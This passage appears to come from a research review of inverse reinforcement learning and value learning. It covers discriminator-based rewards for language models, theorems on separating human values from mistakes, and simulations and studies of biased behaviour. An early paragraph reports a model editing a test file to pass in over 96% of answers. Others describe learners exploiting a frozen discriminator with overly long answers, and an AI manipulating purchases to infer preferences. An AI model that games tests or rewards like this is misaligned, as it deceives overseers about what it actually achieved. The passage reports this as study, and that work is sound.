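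They chose D as the reward because it is always positive, whereas log D is negative and would give a correct answer less reward than a failed one. They associate D with the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, but by the derivative rule used for GAIL, an update that holds D fixed reduces the KL divergence from the expert to the even mixture of expert and learner. Both divergences are zero only when the learner matches the expert.

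Damani and colleagues also tried a version of Countdown, where the discriminator alone barely improved accuracy. The studies differ in several ways, but the critic's written reasoning probably matters. When Cai and colleagues removed it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, close to the 35.7% from fine-tuning. A critic that works through a problem can find that an answer is wrong, while a classifier that outputs one number may rely on more superficial differences.

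Length is one such difference. For stories by Reddit users, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the learner's stories swung between long and short. Damani and colleagues got steadier training by giving summaries of plot, style and tone to the discriminator. Combined with a reward from a language-model judge, this raised the learner's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

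A discriminator can also discourage cheating. In the Countdown experiment, the model could pass by altering the test file, and 10% of the demonstrations did so. Training on the test result alone produced cheating in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. If a learner cheats almost every time, the best discriminator gives cheating a D of about 0.1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.09, so honest solutions earn far more. But this reasoning predicts that cheating should settle near the demonstrations' 10%. The rate may have fallen to 1% because a learner that has almost stopped cheating rarely produces a cheating answer to reward.

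### Using a discriminator after training

All the adversarial methods above retrain the discriminator throughout training. As a test, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fine-tuned student's answers and then froze it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

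Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, traced the same failure to its cause. Despite the title, their demonstrations came from language models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote answers for adults and for children. The discriminator's input was only eight numbers for each answer: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness by another language model, the mix of topics, and the length. The reward was log D. The table shows how often a judge preferred the model trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to the original model. After fine-tuning alone, the judge preferred the trained model 79.0% of the time.

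| Discriminator | With length | Without length |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 58.1% | 83.7% |
| Refitted during training | 85.8% | 84.6% |

The frozen discriminator had learned to associate length with the expert. The average length of the learner's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then, a randomly chosen expert answer outscored a learner's answer only about 8% of the time. Refitting the discriminator kept the average length near 648 tokens.

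Without length as an input, the frozen discriminator worked almost as well as the refitted one, so a fixed discriminator can be a usable reward if it has no easy shortcut. But much of the discriminator's information about quality may have come from the two ratings. Starting from the original model, reinforcement learning on the plain average of those ratings scored 72.4%, compared with 72.1% for the refitted discriminator.

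A discriminator can also recognise an expert's answers without being good at picking the best of a model's answers. In another test, Wiliński and colleagues fitted discriminators that ranked an expert's answer above a model's 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. When they used these discriminators to choose the best of 16 answers from that model, the chosen answer beat a random one in only 58% of decided comparisons.

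Cai and colleagues had more success with their critic. They generated 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% for the smallest model and from 49.1% to 57.9% for one twice the size. The critic could therefore rank answers without an expert's answer to compare them with.

Choosing among 16 answers gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a reward than thousands of training steps do. A stricter test would train a new model from scratch on the final discriminator. GAIL-style rewards failed this test when Sapora and colleagues ran it with simulated robots, but no one seems to have run it on these language-model discriminators. The frozen discriminators had seen only an early version of the learner, so their failures don't show whether a final discriminator would also fail. Cai and colleagues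 report that their critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they could not extract a stable standard from its written explanations.

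## Theory: why behaviour alone does not separate values from mistakes

The theorems on compatible rewards assumed a soft-optimal expert with a known entropy weight. Real people forget things, miss things and give in to habits, often in the same way each time. An observer therefore has to infer both a person's goal and how well they pursue it, and when both are unknown, any behaviour is consistent with any goal.

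### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner p maps a reward to a policy and contains all the person's skills, biases and limits. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer would add no information.

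Every reward then fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. That planner looks contrived, but it is not the only way to explain behaviour wrongly. Suppose a chess player usually plays well but sometimes leaves the queen where the opponent can take it. All these pairs produce the same games:

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What losing the queen was |
|---|---|---|---|
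| Intended | Looks for winning moves, with lapses | Winning | A mistake |
| Full rationality | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the player does, 0 for anything else | What the player wanted |
| Reversed rationality | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the player does, 0 for anything else | What the player least wanted |
| Indifference | Ignores the reward and returns the player's policy | 0 everywhere | Neither good nor bad |
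| Negated intended pair | Does the opposite of what the intended planner would do with the same reward | Losing | A rare success |

The intended pair is the one people would accept as a fair account of the player's aims and failings. Armstrong and Mindermann call the full-rationality, reversed and indifferent pairs degenerate.

The negated pair is (−p, −R), where −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative. The two sign changes cancel, so the negated pair predicts the same behaviour as the intended pair (p, R) in every environment. If the observer knows the planner, watching the expert in a second environment can show which reward is right. If the planner is unknown, watching the expert in more environments can't separate these two pairs.

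An assistant can't solve the problem by hedging either. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. An assistant that doesn't know whether the player wants to win or lose can steer every game to a draw, but it then falls 1 short of the best result in either case, which is half the largest possible shortfall. More generally, a policy's shortfalls under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them is at least half that gap.

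Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. What a person does is a fact, and inferring a goal from it requires a further assumption about how the person plans.

### Whether simplicity favours the intended pair

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest:

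1. Running the planner of any fitting pair on its reward produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest fitting pair.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For full rationality, the program returns a reward of 1 if an action matches the policy and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
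3. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the degenerate ones.

How much simpler the intended pair could be depends on the programming language. The complexity of an object differs between two languages by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like those in step 2 add no more than a length c, and they rely on intuition for how small c should be. Excluding these languages seems fair, since anyone who built the intended pair into a language would already have to know it.

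Simplicity can still matter even when c is small. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of program length. If the degenerate pairs were 20 bits longer than the intended pair, the prior would favour the intended pair by about a million to one. The argument therefore also requires the intended pair to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture.

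One reason they give is that a full account of someone's mistakes is very detailed. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the degenerate pairs are complex too, because they contain the whole policy. The shortest program that generates human behaviour may work by computing plans from goals, in which case the intended pair would add little complexity to that program.

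A better reason is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In studies that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling problem. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If observers divide the same behaviour differently into aims and errors, the division probably depends on something besides the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have searched without success for a simple rule for making this division. Armstrong and Mindermann call that failure indicative but not a proof.

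The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Its two sign changes add only a few bits, and it isn't obvious whether the original or the negated pair is shorter. For example, "choose the move that most helps you win" and "choose the move that least helps you lose" are about equally long.

Other measures of simplicity do not clearly help. Under a penalty for running time, the indifferent pair incurs about the same penalty as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward's, fails because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every kind of regularisation (the penalties that machine learning uses to keep models simple), though Shah finds it suggestive.

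### A chess player who blunders on 5% of moves

The log-probability reward belongs with the full-rationality pair, because with an entropy weight of 1 a planner can pursue it one choice at a time. It gives higher reward to actions a person takes more often, so it counts whatever the person does as what they want.

Suppose a player in a certain kind of position chooses the sound move 95% of the time and blunders 5% of the time. The implied rewards are log 0.95 = −0.05 for the sound move and log 0.05 = −3.0 for the blunder. If we consider this choice alone, a copy trained on these rewards blunders at a rate that depends on its entropy weight:

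| Entropy weight | Chance of a blunder |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0% |

We cannot tell from the player's games which weight is right. The choice probabilities determine only the difference in reward divided by the entropy weight λ, which is log 19, or 2.94. A player with a weight of 1 and a reward difference of 2.94 behaves exactly like one with a weight of 10 and a difference of 29.4. The same holds over many steps, since changing the weight is equivalent to rescaling the reward. Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows λ. If we allow negative weights, a weight of −1 and a difference of −2.94 also fit, which would mean that the player is trying to lose but usually does not.

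Doubling every reward does not change which action is best, so the scale of the reward would be harmless by itself. But the entropy term can describe either a player who tries to win and sometimes slips or one who likes variety. An assistant helping the first player should remove the randomness by setting the entropy weight to 0. If the player instead chooses an unusual opening for fun in 5% of games, and there is no blunder, the implied rewards are still −0.05 and −3.0, but a copy with a weight of 0 never plays the opening. Choosing the weight therefore requires judging whether the rare move was a mistake.

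Lowering the weight also makes common mistakes more frequent. If the player falls into a certain trap in 60% of games, the implied rewards are −0.51 for falling into it and −0.92 for avoiding it, so a copy with a weight of 0 falls into it every time.

### Unlimited data about behaviour

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this easier version of the problem wide open.

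Researchers normally judge a machine learning model by how well it predicts. The most accurate model of the chess player also predicts the blunders, and a system that acts on it will make them. To play better than the player, the system must discard some of the behaviour, and only a model of the player's mistakes can identify which parts. Christiano therefore calls this model of mistakes "the main affair". Existing models of error are simple, and many treat people as choosing at random with a bias towards better actions.

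Christiano doubts that a realistic model would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. A principled answer to what the brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success, which is not what the observer wanted to know.

Christiano concedes that the approach works in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. Chess is another narrow domain where it works, since a program can check whether a move was a blunder, but the rules define winning, so the observer knows the goal before watching anyone play.

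Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to mimicry. This applies only to exact copies. A copy with a lower entropy weight can outplay the person it learned from, and the language-model students that outscored their teachers were trained on a reward that pushed them beyond imitation. Such methods rely on an implicit model of error. For example, lowering the entropy weight treats rare actions as mistakes.

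### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few assumptions about planners and rewards would let an observer infer the rest from data. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between planner-reward pairs that produce the same behaviour. No observation can confirm such an assumption, so it is part of the definition of the person's reward.

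In the post's example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and reports being happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. Without further assumptions, the person could prefer either gift. If we assume that expressions of regret are truthful, the person prefers the sword. A perverse reading is still possible, in which the person wants the sword, also wants to lie about it, and fails at lying.

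Suppose the person can also act to get the sword, and repeatedly does. The perverse reading then holds only if the planner is rational about getting gifts but irrational about discussing them. Such planners are more complex, so a preference for simplicity begins to help rule that reading out.

According to the post, the assumption about regret is only roughly right. People may express regret they don't feel, just as they may thank a relative for a present without meaning it, and a full description of when regret is sincere would be so complicated that much of the benefit of simplicity would be lost. One remedy is to ask people when their regret is genuine, but this assumes that they answer correctly. *New year, new research agenda post* goes further and proposes a model of people that includes their preferences about how they are modelled.

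It is unclear how many assumptions are needed. In a discussion with Armstrong, one commenter argued that a few obvious ones would suffice. The commenter had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing anyone, and thought this was enough to rule out the reversed and indifferent readings. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to reject, but many wrong rewards simpler than the right one remain, and excluding them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. Another commenter suggested requiring a simple reward and a planner that pursues it effectively, but admitted that this tends to select intermediate goals instead of final ones.

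The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes a plan in which people supply the assumptions and definitions and an AI does most of the inference. In a short talk, Armstrong said he hoped a modest set of assumptions would be enough to make use of psychologists' research on biases. He guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest.

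### How people read each other

People constantly judge one another's goals and often get them right, which seems to contradict the theorem. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong explains this by supposing that evolution gave people similar "empathy modules" for estimating what others want. Two people watching a third therefore tend to reach the same conclusion, and the third often agrees with them. The shared modules act as normative assumptions. Armstrong accepts that people should generally trust their intuitions when judging others.

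The concession applies only to typical situations. Empathy may fail for people who have altered their own minds, or for AI systems, and it varies somewhat between cultures. Armstrong also gives the example of a programmer training a program to detect clickbait. The programmer picks the examples and decides when the results look right, so the program learns the programmer's view of what readers really want. That is fine where people agree, but Armstrong expects the program to do poorly in unfamiliar situations.

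A commenter on the post compared values to files on a computer. Neither appears in a physicist's description of particles, but both help to predict what a system will do. A useful definition of values might then need only a rough assumption, such as that people's actions serve their values better than most other actions would. The commenter acknowledged that this definition would be imperfect and that someone would still have to specify the possible actions.

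Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it. To do the same, a machine needs a model of how the agent plans. The designers of their system supplied one in which the agent alternates between planning and acting, so the system can treat a failed plan as a failure and still infer the goal.

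### Speech, feelings and the inside of the head

The chess player may groan after losing the queen and call the move a mistake. In ordinary life this is good evidence that it was one, but the player's complete policy already includes the groan and the words. Under the full-rationality pair, the player simply wanted to groan and to say those words. An observer can treat them as evidence about the move only by assuming that people usually report their mistakes truthfully.

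Asking people to compare outcomes requires assumptions too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that learning a reward from human feedback always means assuming a model of human preferences, even if the designers don't state it.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help separate their values from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She decides to call, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. Calling is rational in both cases, though the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances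 from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This check works only if the program's labels mean what they appear to mean. With a human brain, the observer would first have to work out what its parts represent.

Even a complete description of an agent's program can leave open what the agent values. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it keeps pressing another. The switch may have overridden what the agent wants, as coercive brain surgery might in a person. It may have freed the agent to do what it wanted all along, like release from a social obligation. Or it may have changed what the agent wants, like a change of taste.

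The distinction between values and mistakes matters for any AI system that can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products.

### Imitation and assistance without a full account of values

Copying a person does not require separating values from mistakes, because the copy keeps both. Keeping the mistakes is a drawback, and *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah's summary of the debate, adds that if safe methods can't exceed human performance, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that can.

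Another option is to build AI that helps with limited tasks. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano distinguishes this narrow approach from an ambitious one. An ambitious system learns what a person wants in the very long run and could keep pursuing it after the person's death. A narrow system learns the person's immediate aims, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano argues that researchers have dismissed narrow systems too quickly, since people with capable assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans. But he predicts only that narrow learning would make controlling advanced AI much simpler, not that it would solve the problem completely.

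A commenter on Christiano's earlier essay agreed that modelling every human mistake is about as hard as modelling every human value, but suggested two ways to avoid doing so. One is to give people increasing amounts of information and time to think, and have the AI extrapolate to what they would conclude with unlimited amounts of both. This assumes that longer reflection brings people closer to what they value. The other is to model only the human limitations that matter for catastrophic actions. The commenter conceded that an AI couldn't use such a model to determine whether someone would prefer a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta.

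*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether a person's preferences are the right target. It argues that some values may have no common scale, in which case no single reward function can represent them, and that rational choice theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. It proposes aligning AI systems with normative standards instead. Designers would then not have to infer a utility function from behaviour, but someone would still have to decide which standards are appropriate.

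## Tests of assumptions about human error

No model of human error exactly fits a real person. Researchers have studied how much this matters through theorems, simulations in which they choose the mistakes, and a few studies of people. They can compare the inferred reward with the true one in a simulation but not in a study of people, because nobody has direct access to a person's reward function.

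### Theorems: which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an observer who assumes one decision rule can still infer a good reward from someone who follows another. They assume the observer knows the person's policy exactly. Besides optimal and soft-optimal people, they consider a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ). Q is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, with no entropy bonus, and λ is just the noise level.

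An inferred reward meets their stricter standard if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and their weaker standard if it has the same best policies.

| What the observer gets wrong | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| The entropy weight of a soft-optimal person, or the noise level of a Boltzmann-rational one | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of noise, if the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and the person's most common actions are the best ones in every state | The best policies |
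| Any departure from optimality, if the observer assumes an optimal person | No guarantee |
| The discount factor | No guarantee |
| The transition probabilities | No guarantee |

The first result holds because changing the entropy weight only rescales the inferred reward, apart from shaping. But the weight has to be the same in every state, so the result doesn't cover someone who is more careful in some situations than in others.

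The second result holds because an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the most common action in each state is the best one. That inference is correct for the chess player who blunders on 5% of moves, but wrong for the one who falls into a trap in 60% of games.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, though in 2022 they had expected it to lead to one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Unless actions have no effect on what happens next, any error in the observer's discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee that the inferred reward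 is less than 0.5 from the true one.

This can happen in a version of the courier's problem where the hill is closed and a delivery is now worth 100. The bridge gives 99 immediately, net of the toll. The river path gives 8.5 for the view on the first stage and 100 for the delivery on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the river path is worth 8.5 + 90 = 98.5, so a soft-optimal courier with λ = 1 takes the bridge on 62% of trips.

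An observer knows what deliveries and tolls are worth and wants to infer the value of the view, but assumes a discount factor of 0.89. To explain the courier's choices, the observer has to set the value of the view at 98.5 − 89 = 9.5. A planner that used this reward with the correct discount factor would value the river path at 99.5 and take it every time, although the courier prefers the bridge.

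The error in the view's value is the discount factor's error times the later reward, or 0.01 × 100 = 1. If a delivery were worth 5, the error would be only 0.05. The theorem gives no guarantee for even the smallest discount error because it allows rewards of any size. A planner that kept the factor of 0.89 would still choose the bridge in this city, because its two mistakes would cancel. Larger errors are realistic, since published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary considerably.

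An observer who is wrong about how the environment works can infer the opposite of what a person prefers. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves around a slippery grid, where the action "right" leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so they make "right" equally attractive. An observer who doesn't know about the slipping would conclude that a person with the second reward likes moving straight right, though that person dislikes it. The same problem arises when the person has false beliefs about the environment, because the observer then needs to know which transitions the person expects.

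When the true reward is close to zero, a small error in the observed policy can make an observer infer its negative instead, since both rewards produce nearly random behaviour. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

These theorems concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. They don't establish how common such pairs are among the rewards people actually have. Prior knowledge about the reward can also help. For example, if only one transition has a nonzero reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

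### Simulations: learning the bias from data

Researchers can try to learn a model of human error instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this with simulated people in 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried positive or negative rewards and moves sometimes slipped sideways. An overconfident person underestimated the chance of slipping, an underconfident person overestimated it, and a myopic person planned only a few steps ahead.

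Two others discounted the future hyperbolically. In one common formula, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow (discounted values of 100 and 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.4 and 3.2). A naive discounter doesn't foresee this change of mind and gives in to a nearby temptation on the way to something better, while a sophisticated one foresees it and takes a detour to avoid the temptation. Adding an unbiased person made six types, each with and without random noise in its choices.

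To model the planner, Shah and colleagues used a neural network designed to approximate planning. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Because this still leaves planners and rewards that fit the behaviour but are wrong, they added one of two further assumptions:

- In the first method, they knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. They trained the planner on those and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000.
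- In the second, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that people plan fairly well. They started with a network trained on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned when it used the inferred reward. Each figure is an average over six simulated people.

| Model of the person | Without noise | With noise |
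|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Network, learned from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm, assumed near-optimal | 95.8% | 48.1% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network. This holds for the people without noise, for whom the exact algorithm did best even though five of the six were biased. For the people with noise, the exact algorithm did far worse than the learned planners, scoring 8.7% on the noisy unbiased person. A wrong assumption about noise reduced performance more here than a wrong assumption about bias, which fits the theorem that the optimality model tolerates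 no error.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to map behaviour directly to rewards, without modelling the planner, so it can also learn from gestures, which indicate a goal without being an attempt to reach it. But the training data must pair each piece of behaviour with its true reward. Simulations can supply these pairs, while for human behaviour someone would first have to determine the rewards another way.

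### Better predictions, worse rewards

Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted a person's actions in new grids with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for the unbiased person without noise:

| Model of the person | True reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Network, learned from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
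| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The method that predicted actions most accurately inferred an almost useless reward, and the least accurate method inferred the best one. High accuracy is difficult to reach in these grids because several actions are often equally good. When the planner network and the rewards are both learned from scratch, training only requires that they produce the right actions together. Only that network may then be able to use the inferred reward, and an ordinary planner that optimises it goes to the wrong places.

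*Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) explains why the same thing could happen with human data. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if a minor flaw makes it get two days wrong, it scores 98% and appears to be the worse model. An assistant that relied on the more accurate model would give this person more boring tasks.

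One objection is that the way people work reveals what they are working towards, so the right model should predict better than the others once it has to predict finer details. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but give a historical counterexample. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than tree-based models. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what the person does on day 100. This requires knowing in advance which predictions those are.

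They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working gives her a reward of −1, finishing gives her an unknown reward, and each day of delay reduces that unknown reward slightly. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six idle days, an observer who assumes that Alice is optimal apart from random noise is almost certain that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it on the last day, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise, and the estimated reward returns roughly to its initial value. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

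A person's false beliefs can similarly mislead an observer. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes people know everything relevant might conclude that they like walking. The data can also leave out the person's goal. A website may record a student reading course notes most days but not the exam or the internship that followed.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

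In Alice's case, the observer does better with the right model of her bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person can even be easier to learn from than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control, a stronger reaction to losses than to gains, and several kinds of short-sightedness.

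The first tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer began by treating all 64 as equally likely and updated these probabilities after watching up to 30 steps. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward.

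At its most informative strength, every bias except the one about losses and gains revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, and optimism revealed the most. Many other strengths made inference harder, so this comparison doesn't show that people's actual biases are helpful.

This is because a rational person, like the courier who always takes the river path, may act the same way under many different rewards.

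The effect also appeared in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four rewards. An observer inferring the reward from this behavior had a log loss of 1.38, compared with 1.39 for an observer who had seen nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if the reward gave enough weight to speed. The log loss for this planning horizon was 0.69, about as good as narrowing the four rewards to two. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

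When the observer treated biased people as merely noisy, its log loss was often higher than if it had never watched them. An observer with no data gives each of the 64 rewards a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.2. An observer that becomes confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9.

In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength, or who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, still did much better than one who assumed the errors were noise. These results are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors, partly because the simulation measured average performance and allowed only a few modest rewards, which ruled out the very large rewards that their theorem relies on.

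These simulated people also keep the same bias throughout, whereas a real person may be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human feedback assumes a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the reward of someone whose behaviour is still changing. Under the fixed-policy assumption, a beginner's early mistakes would count as evidence about what the beginner wants.

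### People as judges

Chan and colleagues say they didn't test their findings on people because people have a mixture of biases, some still unidentified, so an experimenter can't assign one bias to each participant. Asking participants for their true rewards doesn't help either, because the same biases may affect their answers. Success in simulation therefore shows that a method works when researchers know the bias, but not that anyone knows real people's biases well enough to use it.

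Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, compared their program's explanations of behavior with people's. The program considers many possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how probable each one is given a few observed actions. They showed people the same actions and asked what explained them.

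In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a character's behaviour in two scenes. They knew that the character had accurate information, and they had seen earlier trips that suggested the character preferred a vegetarian café. In one scene, the character walks towards the café but stops at a doughnut shop next to the route, although another branch of the shop is closer to the start. In the other, the character takes a long way round to the café and never passes close to the doughnut shop. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the character gave in to temptation in the first scene and avoided it in the second.

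The second experiment didn't specify what the character knew or preferred. Participants wrote their own explanations, such as that the character didn't know about the closer doughnut shop. The program and the participants had the same three leading explanations for each scene. Both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences as more likely than inconsistent discounting, which explains these routes only if the values of the two places fall within a narrow range.

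In the third experiment, 50 people saw a character choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% (±7 points) of people's judgements favoured it. A version of the program that left out inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The human result is evidence that people did not simply count choices, but it is also compatible with an even split.

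Agreement with human judges shows that the program reasons about familiar situations as people do, but not that the program or the judges are right, because the character was fictional and had no true preferences to discover. If people's shared intuitions are mistaken, a program that matches them will be mistaken too. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

### Rewards inferred from real behaviour

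Economists who study dynamic discrete choice use very similar mathematics to infer preferences from people's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this field usually assumes that people choose optimally, and that their choices look random only because the observer can't see everything they see. On this view, a courier who rides over the hill on 2% of trips has a reason the observer can't see, such as a closed bridge, and isn't making a mistake or enjoying variety. A copy that never took the hill would then do worse than the courier, but the choice probabilities fit all three explanations equally well.

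Such methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published real-world application of IRL. This improvement is good evidence that the inferred reward helps to choose routes, one of the narrow tasks for which Christiano expected simple models of error to work. It is weaker evidence about what travellers value, since a reward can lead to good routes and still misrepresent people's reasons for choosing them.

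A stronger test would compare what researchers infer from behaviour with separate information about the same people. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* does this for strategies, though not for reward functions. The study inferred the punishment strategies of 2,010 participants from their choices in economic games, assuming that people fail to carry out their strategy 5% of the time, and compared these strategies with the reasons participants gave. The reasons clearly matched the inferred strategy for five strategies, including enforcing norms, reducing inequality and never punishing. For the others, the results were too uncertain to show whether there was a link. People's accounts of their own behaviour are also not fully independent evidence, because people may invent reasons that fit what they did.

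*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* comes closer to testing inferred values. Participants rated items and chose between them. The researchers estimated the hidden values behind these responses, then compared changes in the values with changes in two questionnaires designed to capture everyday fluctuations. They found no significant correlation. The inferred values may have missed real changes in motivation, the questionnaires may have measured something else, or people may have changed too little for a correlation to appear. In a simulation, the researchers could have checked the true values to see which explanation was right.
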